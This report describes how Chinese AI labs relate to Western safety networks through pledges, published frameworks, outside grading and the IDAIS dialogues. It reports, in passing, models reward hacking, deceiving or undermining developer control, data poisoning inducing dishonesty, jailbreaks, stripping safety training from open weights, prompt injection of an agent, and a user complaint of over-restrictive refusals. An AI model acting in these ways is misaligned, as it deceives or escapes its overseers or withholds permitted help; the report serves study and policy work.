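# Chinese AI labs and Western AI safety networks: how researchers and ideas cross the border

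## The labs, the safety researchers and the ways they can be connected

Chinese AI labs are organisations in China that train large general-purpose AI models. Some are companies, such as DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai (also called Zhipu), and others are state-backed institutes, such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory. AI safety is work to prevent severe harm from AI systems. The harm might come from people misusing a system or from loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or stop it. The Western network that researchers have built around this work consists of developers, government institutes, nonprofits, forums and conferences, mostly in the United States, Britain, Canada and Europe.

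Chinese and Western researchers have met and signed joint statements for some years, but it is much less clear how far the Chinese labs take part. Much of the visible contact involves professors and former officials, who cannot make commitments for the companies that train China's frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). A Tsinghua professor's attendance at a summit may indicate what the Chinese government is comfortable with, but it is not evidence that DeepSeek takes part.

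### Three groups on the Chinese side

The research firm SemiAnalysis picked out nine leading companies in its review of Chinese model releases: Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and StepFun (The Indian Express, *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*). Their attitude to safety came up repeatedly at the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC), held every July in Shanghai. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes labs that generally treat safety as a compliance obligation and not as a research priority of their own. The labs follow the government's rules and already find them burdensome. Several people at the conference also blamed American chip restrictions, arguing that a lab short of computing power has less to spare for testing.

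That impression comes from conference conversations, and it has exceptions. Alibaba's Qwen team published a paper in June 2026 on reward hacking, in which an AI agent raises its score on a task without doing the task as intended. Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* reports that the team concluded no patch will remove the problem. ByteDance has a new safety department, according to AI Safety in China, the newsletter of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise that connects Chinese and foreign experts.

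State-backed laboratories are a different kind of organisation, though the distinction is not sharp, since DeepSeek is now partially state-owned, according to Graylin and colleagues. The Shanghai AI Laboratory trains the InternLM family of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. It also maintains OpenCompass, a platform that covers hundreds of tests of language and multimodal models. Its director, Zhou Bowen, spent over a decade at IBM in the United States. He argues that safety should advance as fast as capability, and calls this the "AI-45° Law" because a graph of one against the other would rise at 45 degrees. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* credits the laboratory with much of the best Chinese work on testing for dangerous capabilities.

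The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) is a nonprofit research organisation that dates from 2018. Its chairman, Huang Tiejun, has written about advanced AI for longer than almost anyone in China. But Logogram notes that BAAI has not produced much safety research, so a chairman's views are a poor guide to his own institution's work and a worse guide to that of other institutions. Graylin and colleagues found little public evidence that the Shanghai AI Laboratory has any legal power to demand models from Alibaba or DeepSeek before release. It can test the models these companies publish, but foreigners can do roughly the same.

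The third group, universities and their policy institutes, supplies most of the Chinese regulars at international meetings. Three of them are at Tsinghua University in Beijing: Andrew Yao, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, his field's highest prize; Xue Lan, who runs the Institute for AI International Governance; and Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs who leads the Center for International Security and Strategy. Another is Zeng Yi, who directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) explains that such people matter more than their Western colleagues might expect, because academics in China often carry policy ideas to the leadership and several of these figures advise it directly. A foreign government that wants to know what Beijing thinks about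 AI risk has good reason to invite them, though they have no authority over what Moonshot does before it releases a model.

Some people belong to more than one group. Huang is a professor at Peking University as well as BAAI's chairman, and Zhang Bo, a founder of the AI field in China, holds a post at Tsinghua and is chief scientist at RealAI, a security company. The safety community is small. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 technical papers a month on frontier AI safety and attributed a substantial portion of them to 11 research groups.

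### The Western side

Western developers have their own industry nonprofit, the Frontier Model Forum. It has six members, none of them Chinese: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They share information about risks and support outside research through a common fund, although *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) notes that very few details of the information-sharing are public. Developers also deal with each other directly, as when Anthropic and OpenAI ran a pilot exercise in 2025 to evaluate alignment, meaning whether models behave as their developers intend.

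The British and American governments have AI safety institutes that test advanced models for dangerous abilities, for instance in biology or hacking. According to Singer and colleagues, the British institute started with an annual budget of £50 million and over 100 staff. It is now called the AI Security Institute, and the American one is called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which describes itself as China's counterpart to these institutes, was set up in February 2025 as a network of existing institutions.

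The Western safety network also includes nonprofits. METR and Apollo Research evaluate models, the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco organises public statements, and the Future of Life Institute campaigns and grades developers. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), DeepSeek failed, as did the American company xAI and the French company Mistral. Being graded on the index does not count as participation. These nonprofits have almost no Chinese equivalent because independent safety work in China has "basically no money", according to ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Safety Money Problem*. A Western nonprofit looking for a Chinese counterpart will usually find a university or a state institute.

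Research hubs provide many of these connections, including university groups at Oxford, Cambridge and Berkeley, the Mila institute in Quebec, and the fellowship programme MATS (Machine Learning Alignment & Theory Scholars). Their members move between projects, and many appear in the same documents. The largest of these documents is probably the International AI Safety Report, an evidence review started by the British government in 2023 and led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

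### What anquan means

Much confusion about Chinese AI safety starts with the word anquan (安全), which means both "safety" and "security". It is the second half of the Chinese terms for national security and cybersecurity, as DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) points out, and it is also the usual translation of "safety" in "AI safety". Translators sometimes give both words, as when ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* renders the title of a Chinese think tank's study as "AI Safety/Security Research Report". When Britain's AI Safety Institute was renamed the AI Security Institute, a Chinese reader would have had trouble seeing what had changed.

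Standards that the Cyberspace Administration of China released in March 2025 are a good example of anquan in the security sense, and much of what they require is censorship. They list 31 risks that developers must guard against, starting with violations of "core socialist values". Developers must also keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it every month. The accompanying sample questions treat Taiwan's democratisation as a threat to national unity, according to the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and politics.

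The safety sense appears in a policy that the same regulator issued in May 2026 with the economic planner and the industry ministry. The policy names "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Researchers at METR would recognise this problem. The Tribune's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that developers must get better at detecting, interrupting and reversing improper behaviour by their agents.

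The Chinese term AI anquan also covers cybersecurity. In March 2026, China's cybersecurity emergency team warned about OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that attackers could trick into leaking its user's data by hiding instructions in a web page. A week later, the Ministry of State Security published guidance titled "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", a phrase that drew over a million views on the social network RedNote, according to AI Safety in China. So a Chinese text on AI anquan may concern what a chatbot says about Taiwan, whether a hacker can hijack an agent, or whether anyone can switch the agent off. Since the title alone doesn't make clear which is meant, readers usually have to look at the tests and duties the text sets out.

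How much weight each meaning of anquan carries is in dispute. The China Media Project warns against reading Western concerns into the word. In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies signed a pledge on AI anquan, and ten of them also helped draft the 2025 standards. The Project infers that the pledge, like the standards, puts political security first. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive. Any company that wants to launch a chatbot in China has to satisfy the regulator, so helping to draft the regulator's tests is weak evidence of what else the company worries about.

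More recent evidence is mixed. In Graylin and colleagues, Triolo writes that public safety and social stability have dominated the Chinese debate, but that this is beginning to change. Graylin's contacts close to the regulators told him that in practice "safety" still means security and information control. AI Safety in China reports that a major state-affiliated think tank has acknowledged the risk of losing control of very advanced AI, but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. Loss of control is now part of the official vocabulary, but it seems to rank some way below public safety and social stability.

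### How contact began, to the end of 2023

A few Chinese scientists were thinking about these questions early. In 2015 Huang Tiejun published an article on machines that might surpass the human brain. He was hopeful but wrote that "whether we'll encounter angels or devils remains to be seen". Concern about catastrophic risk had spread among technical experts by the late 2010s, according to Singer and colleagues, and in 2019 Fu Ying led work on principles calling for AI to be safe and controllable. In 2021 Huang and six co-authors published a paper on the risks of artificial general intelligence. Logogram finds its categories close to Western thinking but its details muddled. The same year, a government advisory body under Xue Lan issued ethical norms that included a call to keep AI under human control at all times. The binding rules of those years instead covered recommendation algorithms,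 deepfakes and, from 2023, the political content of chatbots.

Contact with the West became public in 2023. Huang signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a six-month pause on models larger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest. In May, Chinese academics and industry leaders joined the signatories of the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement, which listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In October, several prominent Chinese scientists signed another letter with Western colleagues in Oxford. In November, the British government held the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park, and invited China despite fierce opposition at home and abroad. A vice-minister of science and technology led a Chinese delegation of academics, according to DigiChina. China joined the United States, the European Union and Britain in signing the Bletchley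 Declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier AI. Britain and the United States announced their safety institutes at the same summit.

### Four degrees of participation

"Taking part" can mean very different things, and it helps to separate four of them.

1. Signing a pledge: Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments, a set of voluntary company promises on frontier AI safety from the Seoul summit of May 2024.
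2. Attending a meeting: Z.ai regularly sends representatives to international gatherings on AI safety, according to the China Media Project.
3. Publishing comparable work: in July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI released a framework for identifying, evaluating and reducing catastrophic risks, which *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) describes as a model for other developers.
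4. Doing joint work: Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge co-led the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a report on AI risks and how countries prepare for them.

A lab doesn't have to form these connections in any particular order. A company can publish excellent safety research without meeting anyone from abroad, or sign a pledge and publish nothing. The connections differ in how much effort they take and how easily an outsider can check them. Signing a pledge takes little effort, while publishing a test takes staff and computing time and gives other researchers something they can try to repeat.

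Diplomats call talks between governments Track 1 and talks between non-officials, such as scientists and former ministers, Track 2. The American and Chinese governments held a Track 1 meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. On Track 2, the Brookings Institution in Washington and Fu Ying's centre at Tsinghua have convened experts on AI and national security since 2019. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) credits those talks with helping to prepare the Geneva meeting. Talks on either track can achieve their aims without anyone from a company lab taking part.

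Joint reports differ in how directly they involve Chinese AI companies, so it matters who is named in them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI beside researchers from Apollo Research, Oxford and Berkeley. This is real collaboration, but Concordia AI does not train frontier models. The World Internet Conference report involves the companies more directly, since its contributors include staff of Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei and MiniMax, along with Western experts from organisations such as the nonprofit SaferAI. But some of the people listed only sent comments, and the writing group came from two Beijing universities, Zeng's institute and the conference's own staff. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai are not listed. DeepSeek did sign the December 2024 pledge, which makes it a participant in the first degree, but in a scheme run by a Chinese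 industry alliance.

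## What Chinese labs have signed and what they have published

### The Seoul commitments

Chinese labs have signed two main pledges on frontier AI safety, one international and one domestic. The international one is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the UK government announced on the opening day of the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. The British and South Korean governments had persuaded 16 companies to agree to them.

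A company that signs must assess the risks of its models at every stage of their life. It must decide in advance which severe risks would be intolerable, set thresholds for them, and explain how it will keep its models below those thresholds. If it cannot, it must "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* also lists a promise to keep investing in safety evaluation. Each signatory has to publish a safety framework that explains how it will do all this. MLex (2025) reports that the organisers expected the frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, so the pledge is fairly easy to check by seeing whether a company had published one by then.

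Z.ai was the only Chinese company on the original list, though the organisers had wanted more. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, reports that they approached Chinese companies before the summit, and that the companies' absence did not necessarily reflect a lack of interest. He has no direct testimony about why they stayed away, but he describes a pattern that may help explain it. Chinese policymakers like to be able to trace an idea to Chinese roots, so they often launch a domestic version of an initiative before joining a foreign one. For example, China announced its own Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration. If the pattern held in 2024, a company that signed in Seoul was getting ahead of its government, and most companies might have preferred to wait.

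Z.ai evidently saw some advantage in signing. In the prospectus for its stock-market listing, it told investors that it was the only Chinese company to sign at the summit, according to *The Chinese lab getting serious about AI safety* in the newsletter Inferential Gap (2026).

On 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit, British officials added more organisations to the list on the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page. MLex reported a significant increase in the number of Chinese companies on it, including MiniMax, which is backed by Alibaba and Tencent.

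### The Chinese pledge and its second version

In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and Z.ai, signed a domestic pledge called the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), a consortium guided by the industry ministry, sponsored the pledge. The ministry's think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), announced it.

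Singer found that some of the Chinese pledge's wording was identical to the Seoul text and concluded that Seoul had directly inspired it. The table follows his comparison, and the details of the Seoul clauses come from MLex and Computer Weekly.

| | Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Chinese commitments, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | British and South Korean governments | AIIA, under the industry ministry's guidance |
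| Testing | Assess risks over the model's whole life; red-team (attack the model deliberately) to find severe threats | Red-team to find severe threats |
| Thresholds | Define in advance which severe risks are intolerable | Not a focus |
| If risks stay too high | Do not develop or deploy the model | Not a focus |
| Openness | Publish a safety framework; be transparent about the model's abilities and limits | Be transparent with the government and the public about abilities, limits and risks |
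| Organisation | Accountable governance structures | Internal structures for the security of frontier systems |
| Data and infrastructure | Less detailed | Fuller security requirements |
| Open-source models | No specific line | A specific line on appropriate safety measures |
| Wider aims | Research on the risks of large models; use of AI on global problems | The same |

The main difference is that a Seoul signatory has to say in advance what would make it hold back a model. As Singer describes the Chinese text, a company could keep its promises by red-teaming a model thoroughly, telling the government and the public what it found, and releasing the model anyway. He suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive when Beijing, after its crackdown on technology companies, wanted to show that it welcomed AI. However, the Chinese pledge does deal with open-source models, where Chinese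 labs have the most influence abroad.

State sponsorship also affects why companies sign voluntary pledges. AIIA working groups produced an earlier industry pledge in 2019 and 2020, and Singer traces China's binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes to those groups' recommendations. An AIIA pledge may therefore be an early version of rules its signatories will later have to follow. This gives companies good reason to take the text seriously, but also a reason to sign it regardless of what they think of the risks.

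CnAISDA released a second version of the commitments at WAIC in July 2025, with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks and international cooperation. DeepSeek did not sign this time. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* calls its absence conspicuous but does not explain it. The AIIA has also organised separate commitments on the safety of AI agents, which 13 companies signed, according to AI Safety in China.

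### Who has delivered

By the February 2025 deadline for the Seoul commitments, Z.ai had given no evidence of acting on any of the five main areas, according to an independent tracker that Inferential Gap cites. MiniMax had only just joined. Later that year, AI Frontiers reported that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published a safety framework, and none is Chinese. Most are American, but the list includes Naver of South Korea, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Cohere of Canada. IBM, Samsung and Mistral, which also signed in Seoul, are not on the list either. Publishing a framework was still fairly new in 2025. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) noted that the number of companies with frameworks had more than doubled that year.

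The Future of Life Institute, which gathered evidence for its latest AI Safety Index until June 2026, still found no published framework at Z.ai, Alibaba or DeepSeek.

Chinese companies have done somewhat better with safety evaluations, which report on existing models. Five of ten leading companies publish them, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, a podcast episode from summer 2026. Chinese labs release models rapidly, though, and most releases come without a published safety test. SemiAnalysis found that Chinese developers publish tests for just 3.6% of their model releases, according to The Indian Express. This figure is much lower because it counts releases rather than companies. A company that has published a test for only one of its thirty models still counts among the five.

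### What outside graders find

The Future of Life Institute's index grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. Seven experts read the evidence and assign grades, which the institute averages. One of the seven, Zeng Yi, works in Beijing.

Z.ai and Alibaba each received a D- and DeepSeek an F. On a scale where an A is worth 4 points, Z.ai scored 0.88, Alibaba 0.87 and DeepSeek 0.47. Anthropic scored highest at 2.66 and Mistral lowest at 0.33. All three Chinese companies failed on risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous capabilities and outside testing before release. They did better on current harms, which includes benchmark performance and user privacy. Z.ai and Alibaba each got a C- there, ahead of Meta's D-.

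The Future of Life Institute attributes the Chinese companies' grades largely to the regulatory environment rather than to safety leadership by the companies, and describes leaving everything to government guidance as "complete passivity" in the face of very advanced AI. It credits Z.ai with some safety research of its own and useful arrangements for responding to incidents, and Alibaba with disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave. The entry for DeepSeek lists no progress. Of the three, only Z.ai answered the institute's survey.

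Many of the index's indicators depend on what a company discloses, so a lab with careful internal practices but no public documents would score badly. Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform avoids some of this problem by testing the models.

The platform gives each model two kinds of score. The capability score measures how well the model performs tasks that could contribute to harm, such as hacking. The safety score measures its safeguards and behaviour, for example whether it answers honestly, and a higher score is better. Concordia AI plots the two scores against each other because weak safeguards matter more when a model can do a lot of damage. It also publishes a risk index for each domain. The version described in the podcast covers 47 models and five domains: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks, manipulation and loss of control.

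The first report, for the third quarter of 2025, covered 15 developers. *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* reports that in one group of safeguard tests, only 40% of models scored above 80 and a fifth scored below 60. Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT models were the only families that stayed above 80 throughout. On MASK, an honesty test, only four models scored above 80, and 30% scored below 50. Dishonesty matters because a model that misreports its own abilities or intentions is harder to control.

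AI Safety in China reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold.

Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, an American research nonprofit, reached much the same ordering through his work on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. He found OpenAI's and Anthropic's models the hardest to break, Google's and xAI's easier, and Chinese models easier still. It is reassuring that FAR.AI and Beijing-based Concordia AI agree, particularly as Concordia has no obvious reason to flatter American companies. The Cognitive Revolution's host concludes that OpenAI and Anthropic account for most of the American lead, and that the other American companies look much more like the Chinese ones.

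### The Shanghai framework and its tests

The only substantial Chinese framework for frontier risks is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework of July 2025, written by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI rather than by a company. Its structure resembles what signatories agreed to in the Seoul commitments.

The laboratory starts with a list of seven risks to test for: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, persuasion and manipulation, strategic deception, AI research that escapes human control, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. For each, the assessors consider the environment in which people would use the model, the source of the threat, and the capability that would make the harm possible. For cyberattacks, for instance, they would ask what systems the model can reach, who might misuse it, and whether it can find and exploit a vulnerability without help.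 A dangerous capability is less worrying if the model has no access to anything it could damage.

The assessors then draw two lines. A red line marks an outcome that nobody should accept. A yellow line comes earlier and marks a concrete scenario that could lead there, so crossing it serves as a warning. Test results place each model in one of three zones, and each zone has its own response:

- In the green zone, the developer can release the model in the ordinary way and keep monitoring it.
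- In the yellow zone, the developer should strengthen its safeguards and restrict how people can use the model.
- In the red zone, the developer should suspend deployment, development or both.

The laboratory's AI45Lab also recommends repeating the assessment periodically, since a model's users may find new ways to use it.

The companion report applied this method to about 20 Chinese and foreign models. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most models were in the green zone for self-replication and deception, though some reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) had reached the yellow zone. Most models were in the yellow zone for persuasion because they were effective at changing people's minds. The testers were least certain about biology and chemistry, where they could not rule out that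 most models belonged in the yellow zone. They said they would need more detailed work on how an attack might unfold before claiming more.

These results are over a year old, and the laboratory has since updated its tests. The newer version has 17 complex hacking scenarios and examines how agents change as they add to their own memory and tools. In these tests, models became dishonest even on unrelated subjects when only 1 to 5% of their training data was contaminated. Newer reasoning models were much more persuasive than their predecessors.

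This is considerable evidence that Chinese safety research is converging with Western practice. The laboratory ran its evaluations on Inspect, software from the British AI Security Institute, and AI Frontiers reports that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark saw a growing resemblance to British and American evaluations in both risks and methods. It is weaker evidence about companies, because a framework that calls for a pause in the red zone will only stop a developer that has agreed to follow it.

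### Z.ai's money and its staged release

In summer 2026 Z.ai made two announcements that went further than anything Chinese companies had previously said about frontier safety. The first was a letter to staff on 11 July, in which co-founder Tang Jie set out a research plan called "Touch High". TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines "Touch High" plan for AGI research* (2026) lists the plan's four priorities as long tasks, autonomous agents, models that train themselves, and "extreme safety governance". Tang wrote that the company planned to "commit resources on the order of ten billion" to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal parts produce its decisions.

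Inferential Gap presumes that Tang's ten billion was in renminbi, which would be around $1.5 billion. That would be a very large sum for this research field, and more than a third of the roughly $4 billion that Z.ai was raising from investors at the time. It is only a plan, and Tang gave no timetable in the published extracts. He was writing after a volatile week for Z.ai's shares, when he had to persuade staff and investors that expensive research was worth more than quick revenue, and the letter shows that he thought safety would help that case. Whether Z.ai hires many interpretability researchers will be better evidence of what it intends to spend.

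Z.ai made the second, more concrete announcement on 14 August, when it launched GLM-5.3, a model with strong hacking abilities, and withheld its weights. According to Inferential Gap, Z.ai said it had used the model to find nearly 2,500 real software vulnerabilities. GLM-5.3 also led a benchmark for finding and confirming such flaws, though it was well behind Anthropic's restricted Mythos model at exploiting them.

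Z.ai released the model in stages. Subscribers to its coding products got access first, through Z.ai's own servers, where a separate classifier and a monitor of the model's reasoning check for harmful activity. Selected security partners were to test it next, then outside software developers were to get access. The weights came last because these monitors don't cover downloaded copies, which have only the safety training in the model itself. TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026) reported that Z.ai would publish the weights two weeks after launch, after further safety evaluation, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* confirms that it did so after testing with vetted security partners.

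Inferential Gap believes this is the first time a Chinese developer has explicitly staged a release for safety reasons. Moonshot had waited 11 days before releasing the weights of its Kimi K3 model, but apparently for technical reasons. The newsletter also makes two criticisms that seem right. A fixed date makes little sense if the purpose is to find out whether a model is safe, since the tests might go badly. And people who download a model can easily remove its safety training by suppressing the internal patterns associated with refusing a request. Z.ai did not say whether its testers had tried this. The safety training does seem to have had some effect. In a post on the model's download page titled *Safety Maxxed to oblivion*, a user called GrizzlyBear5678 complained that it sometimes prevented him from getting anything done.

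OpenAI and Anthropic have taken a more permanent approach, requiring organisations to register before they can use the models most capable of hacking. Z.ai's restrictions lasted two weeks, but they gave other Chinese labs a local precedent. AI Safety in China has since reported that Moonshot is curbing the use of Kimi for cyber offence.

### The forum without Chinese members

Chinese labs do not belong to the Frontier Model Forum, so they can read its public work but miss its members' private exchange of information about risks. The forum's *Publications* include briefs on setting thresholds for safety frameworks, which came out on the day British officials added MiniMax and others to the Seoul list, and on testing models for dangerous knowledge in several languages. If a member discovers a new way to get a model to help with a biological weapon, it can warn the other members through the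 forum, but DeepSeek would not be among them. One of the forum's 2026 briefs concerns adversarial distillation, in which a company trains its model on a rival's outputs without permission. American developers have publicly accused Chinese labs of this, which would make Chinese membership awkward.

### Why the frameworks are missing

The simplest explanation for the missing frameworks is that Chinese companies are not worried enough to write them. This fits the impression from WAIC that labs treat safety as a compliance obligation. It also fits the case of Z.ai, which missed the Seoul deadline, then advertised its signature to investors, and does not seem to have suffered much for breaking the promise.

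The Cognitive Revolution's host offers a kinder explanation. His best guess is that companies and officials in China both regard setting standards as the government's job, so a company that published its own would be overstepping. Some evidence supports this. The Cyberspace Administration of China deals with companies every week and sometimes every day, and in 2023 it kept them from launching chatbots for about six months while officials wrote the rules. The state also produces its own frameworks, including the AI Safety Governance Framework, the third version of which a national standards committee issued in September 2026.

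But a division of labour works only if the government does its share, and it is unclear whether it does on frontier risks. Zhang Linghan, a law professor who directs an AI governance institute in Beijing, has explained that Chinese regulation of frontier AI doesn't require regular red-teaming. According to ChinAI, she said it depends mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers" and on their reporting to the government in time. CAICT's safety benchmark included tests for power-seeking when it started in April 2024, but ChinAI found that an update a year later reported only on hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up. If companies leave severe risks to the state while the state relies on the conduct of their researchers, perhaps no one is responsible for setting a threshold.

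The division of labour may explain why Alibaba has never published a framework, but it does not fit the companies that signed in Seoul as well. Z.ai and MiniMax each promised foreign governments that they would publish a framework, and it is hard to see why they signed if publishing one is overstepping. Z.ai seems not to have got round to it.

Western companies have kept the same promise more often, though what they published is not always worth much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded twelve published frameworks and found commitments so vague that readers would struggle to tell whether a company had kept them. It calculates that a company that adopted every good practice found among its peers would score 54%, triple the current median of around 18%.

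Labs have been particularly bad at keeping the most demanding part of the Seoul commitments, the promise to stop. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally, according to the Future of Life Institute, and some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. A Chinese lab that published a typical Western framework would therefore commit itself to little, but outsiders could judge it against what it had published. The institute could criticise Anthropic for going back on its pledge to pause because Anthropic had published the pledge.

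The China Media Project argues that the Chinese pledge puts political security first. If so, the pledge and the Seoul commitments may use the same terms to mean different things. Red-teaming in the Seoul commitments means looking for severe threats, such as help with weapons, while in the regulator's 2025 standards it means working through the question bank, which includes political questions. A company could red-team diligently under those standards without ever asking its model about a pathogen.

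To see what such testing produces, the Project asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend exchange programmes on Uyghur culture. Z.ai's and DeepSeek's models recommended none and replied that the government was working hard to preserve the culture of every ethnic group. Alibaba's model named some programmes but steered the user towards official ones. These answers don't show what else the companies test for. Z.ai, which also signed the pledge, has publicly described its safeguards, and the monitors it built for GLM-5.3 detect hacking, which has little to do with what a chatbot says about Uyghurs. When a signatory publishes no safety tests, outsiders can't tell which kind of red-teaming it promised to do.

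## Meetings, institutes and intermediaries that connect the two sides

A lab that publishes nothing about its safety tests could still discuss them privately with foreign researchers, as Frontier Model Forum members do with each other. For Chinese labs, the nearest equivalents are expert dialogues, joint reports and the events around WAIC. Some of these list their signatories or contributors, so readers can count how many came from the labs.

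### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are closed meetings at which Chinese and Western scientists try to agree on a statement about severe risks from AI. Four scientists started them in 2023: Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu who founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR). The Safe AI Forum supports the series and, according to the IDAIS website, takes no funding from corporate AI labs.

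Each meeting needs a host with good local connections. *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023) lists the organisers of the first dialogue, near Oxford, as FAR.AI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley and the Ditchley Foundation. Tsinghua AIR's *Hinton, Bengio, Zhang Ya-Qin, and Others Sign Consensus* (2024) credits the second, in Beijing, to the "Institute of Wisdom", evidently a literal translation of BAAI's Chinese name. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute were partners for the fourth. The organisers also travel between meetings. In March 2026 the Safe AI Forum's head, Fynn Heide, took a delegation to Yao's college at Tsinghua, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). A month later Yao was in London for the fifth dialogue.

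The five meetings have each produced a statement:

- Oxford, October 2023: the scientists called for coordinated global action on safety research and governance, shortly before the Bletchley summit.
- Beijing, March 2024: they proposed red lines against AI systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators, or help people to build weapons of mass destruction or conduct cyberattacks.
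- Venice, September 2024: they called AI safety a "global public good". They asked for joint emergency preparations, safety guarantees for advanced systems, and research on how to verify what developers and states claim about safety.
- Shanghai, July 2025: they warned that some existing systems already showed the ability and tendency to undermine their developers' control. They wanted mandatory safety testing, red lines that outsiders can verify, and systems that are safe by design.
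- London, April 2026: they turned to misuse, and warned that individuals and groups with minimal resources would gain some of the hacking abilities of states within a year.

The statements have become more practical. The London text, published in full in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), asks governments and developers to agree on levels of hacking ability that would trigger testing and a delay before a model's release. The signatories want these levels in "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". Developers would also give vetted defenders early access so they could fix flaws before anyone else found them. The signatories consider delays especially important for open-weight models, the kind Chinese labs mostly publish, because these cannot be recalled after release. Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 four months later partly resembled this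 advice, but there is no evidence that Z.ai was following it.

The scientists take their statements to people who could act on them. In Beijing they met senior officials and chief executives on the second day, and the organisers say the officials were enthusiastic. In Shanghai they again met officials, along with senior executives of Chinese technology companies. In *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), Zhang Ya-Qin says that many governments, including China's, have used the statements as a source when writing policies and regulations. He gives no example, and as a founder of the dialogues, he has an interest in their success.

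The evidence of influence is somewhat better for the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Its director, Zhou Bowen, proposed yellow and red lines for AI at WAIC in July 2024, four months after the Beijing statement. Two of its researchers signed the Venice statement that September. Five of the seven risks in the laboratory's 2025 framework closely match items on the Beijing list. The overlap is considerable, although the laboratory could have taken these ideas from elsewhere, since many Western safety researchers were discussing them.

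Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares the dialogues with the Pugwash conferences, at which scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons. Those conferences contributed to several arms control treaties, including the Partial Test Ban Treaty, and won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. The comparison is encouraging, but it leaves out that governments owned the nuclear weapons, while companies train most frontier AI models. Dialogues about AI therefore have to reach the companies too, either directly or through a government willing to regulate them.

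### Singapore's exchange and the international report

Singapore's government runs the International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety, which includes more people from industry. The first meeting, in April 2025, produced the first Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities. A second meeting followed in May 2026. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* updates the list. Casper and Mindermann (2026) were two of its three lead writers, and more than 100 people from 13 countries contributed.

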